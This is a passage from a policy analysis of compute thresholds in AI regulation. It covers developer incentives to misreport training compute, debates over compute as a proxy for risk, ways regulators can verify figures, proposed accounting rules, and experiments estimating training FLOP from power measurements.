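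A company's interests can also bias its figure. It may prefer a low figure to avoid legal duties, and Erben and colleagues list under-reporting for this reason among their main concerns about compliance with the AI Act. A low figure also makes the developer look efficient. But a company seeking investment may prefer a high figure, to appear to have trained on a very large scale. These motives don't show that any company has misreported. They can also conflict, because a company that gave investors a high figure and a regulator a low one would leave two statements to compare.

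Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use DeepSeek-V3 to show how a narrow count can make a model look cheap. They argue that the reported $6 million greatly understates V3's cost because it excludes the R1 model used to help train it. DeepSeek's later figure for R1 suggests that including it would have added only about 5% to the reported cost, if the version used to train V3 cost about as much as the R1 in that figure.

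Bias does more damage than random error of the same size. With random errors and a 30% margin, a regulator would miss one or two models above the EU's higher threshold. If every provider instead reported the lowest figure the margin allows, the regulator would miss about six, because a model trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported at 10^25. Averaging more figures would not reveal the bias, because they would all be too low.

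### Whether to rely on compute at all

Even an accurate count of compute is useful only if compute helps identify the models that need attention. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus on this in the literature: some researchers support compute thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them, and others would combine them with measures that track risk more closely.

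Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because its links to loss, capability and risk are all inexact, and they would use it only as a first filter. They conclude that crossing a compute threshold should mainly trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and that the results of those assessments, not the compute, should determine which costly safety measures a company has to keep.

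Other laws use simple numbers in this way. Heim and Koessler cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they pose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, also treats a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny and calls for a way to update it.

A threshold that selects models for evaluation works much better when it wrongly includes a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one, because the evaluation can show that the included model is harmless. A dangerous model below the threshold is not evaluated unless the law has another way to include it. The EU can designate such models, but SB 53 has no equivalent power.

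Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues against relying on compute. Cohere develops AI and has an interest in how governments regulate models. Its paper draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of the company's research lab, who considered fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

One objection is that nobody has defined well enough how to count training compute. Cohere asks how to treat mixture-of-experts models, products that pass text through several models in turn, and models that several organisations trained. Adding up every component could exaggerate the risk of a product made from many weak models, while counting each one separately could understate what they can do together.

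Erben and colleagues reply that the hardware method works for any architecture, and they propose standard rules for the harder cases. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method is not critical, because the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. This argument works for a model that exceeds the threshold tenfold, but not for the dozen or more models that may be within a factor of two of it. Cohere says that clearer rules could solve the problem, but Erben and colleagues concede that each new definition encourages developers to find designs that satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose.

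The other main objection is that the link between compute and capability is unstable. Cohere points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, performs worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares the models' sizes, not their training compute. Training Llama 3 8B used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies about 15 trillion tokens, almost as many as for Llama 3.1 405B.

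*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, gives evidence that a small increase in training compute can accompany a large gain in capability. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with additional reasoning training that used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. If so, the score rose 29 percentage points with a difference in compute well within the EU's 30% margin of error. Some of the gain came from letting o1 reason for longer when answering, which uses no training compute.

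*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if a user can improve a model by spending more compute on each answer, a model below the training threshold might match one above it. However, a weak model may stop improving long before it has used all the compute available. Including this compute in the threshold would also be difficult, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. *Beyond Training* finds that every compute threshold regime it examined attaches duties to training compute, and none to the compute used for answering.

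Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler expect compute to become a less useful measure if the scaling laws stop holding, though they think this would happen gradually. They also argue that a developer can't avoid the law simply by using less training compute, because the same methods would then produce a weaker model. Cohere responds that thresholds may encourage developers to look for methods that improve a model without adding training compute. A capable model could then fall below the threshold even if its reported compute were accurate.

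Much of the remaining disagreement is about what could replace compute. Cohere suggests examining the models that score highest on regularly updated tests of capability or risk, and considering how people use them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also advises against using training compute alone. But test scores and user numbers come too late for the first decision, so Heim and Koessler would still base that on compute. Their position is more persuasive if the law needs to give early warning, but it is a much weaker reason to leave models below the threshold unexamined after release.

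### Checking with records and witnesses

The simplest check is to compare a hardware-based estimate with an operation count. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. This would catch only gross errors. A developer's two estimates could be 9 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which are on opposite sides of the threshold but differ by less than a factor of ten. The regulator could ask the developer to explain smaller gaps, but the inputs would still come from the developer.

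Cloud companies can provide more independent evidence. Many developers rent chips from these companies, which already record how many chips each developer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Multiplying the chips' peak speed by time and an assumed utilization gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. This evidence is weaker when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to such records. They suggest developers could volunteer the records as proof.

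Regulators also need to find training runs that nobody has declared. They could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, or keep a register of large computing clusters. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s. About 100,000 H100 chips reach that speed, and at 40% utilization they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. But the 16,384 chips Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B have a combined peak of only 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A register with that limit could miss a cluster that had trained a model using almost four times the compute set as the EU's threshold.

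A more thorough version requires a data centre's operator to account for all the work its chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes adding up the declared and verified uses and checking that too little capacity remains for a prohibited run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that uncertain utilization may leave significant error bars. For example, 16,384 H100s running for 90 days could perform 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed. If their utilization is uncertain by eight percentage points, the total is uncertain by 10^25 FLOP, which equals the EU's higher threshold.

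Whistleblowers can reveal errors that don't appear in the records. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff at developers and cloud companies. The AI Act already applies the EU's general whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU rules.

Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could expose a false figure, but it would also flag developers with unusually efficient methods, such as DeepSeek. An unusually high score therefore justifies a request for records but doesn't prove that the reported figure is wrong.

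### Rules for an auditable count

A reported compute total is easier to check when everyone knows what it should include. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles, starting with counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including data preparation, teacher models and abandoned versions. Developers could leave out openly available resources made by others and work done only to reduce risks to society. They could use reasonable estimates, but would have to produce an itemized report that an auditor could examine. The law would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and governments would regularly update both the thresholds and the accounting rules.

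The principles are stricter than the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, which would leave out recomputation and discarded versions. Casper and colleagues consider these exclusions loopholes. They would also let regulators count resources that the developer had recently released to the public, which would close the gap in the EU's guidelines that allows a developer to reduce its total by publishing its synthetic data.

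However, counting the whole project makes the total harder to define. Casper and colleagues admit that basic research may contribute to several models, with no clear way to divide it among them. If the count included experiments, a threshold chosen for training runs would also cover many more models, so lawmakers would have to raise it to keep the same scope. The itemized report would be useful under either definition, because a regulator could add or remove a category without asking the developer to redo the count.

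### Estimating compute from electricity use

An inspector may be able to estimate training compute without relying on a developer's account. A 2026 experiment at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, described in *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, tested this on a small computer that draws at most 25 watts. The estimator had no access to the training code. It used measurements of power and memory activity in a formula that amounts to

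FLOP ≈ (E − M − P × t) / e

E is the energy used above the computer's idle level, M is the energy used to move data to and from memory, P × t is a fixed power overhead multiplied by the running time, and e is the energy per operation. The researcher set the constants using workloads with a known operation count, then tested the formula on other workloads.

The workloads imitated the training of small language models, using random tokens instead of real text. Of 26 versions, 21 kept the chip busy at least 80% of the time. In each of 200 trials, the researcher used 14 of these 21, chosen at random, to set the constants and tested the estimate on the other seven. The average error was 4.5%, with almost no bias toward high or low estimates, but 59% of the trials included at least one workload with an error above 10%.

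A follow-up tested 88 workloads on two linked Nvidia V100s, an older data-centre chip. The best version had a median error of 10.4%. If the errors were roughly normally distributed, about 90% of the estimates would be within 25% of the true count, slightly better than the EU's margin requires. A simple formula using only electricity had a median error of 12.9%, and adding measurements of data traffic made its estimates worse. This suggests that an inspector might need little more than a power meter. Deliberate attempts to disguise a workload make the estimates less accurate.

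These tests differ greatly from a cluster with tens of thousands of chips, where faults and waiting for data also affect energy use. The constants must be recalibrated for each type of hardware using workloads with a known operation count. A power meter also registers the energy used for recomputation, which the EU excludes from its compute total, so an inspector would need to know how much work the chips had repeated to compare the reading with the legal threshold.
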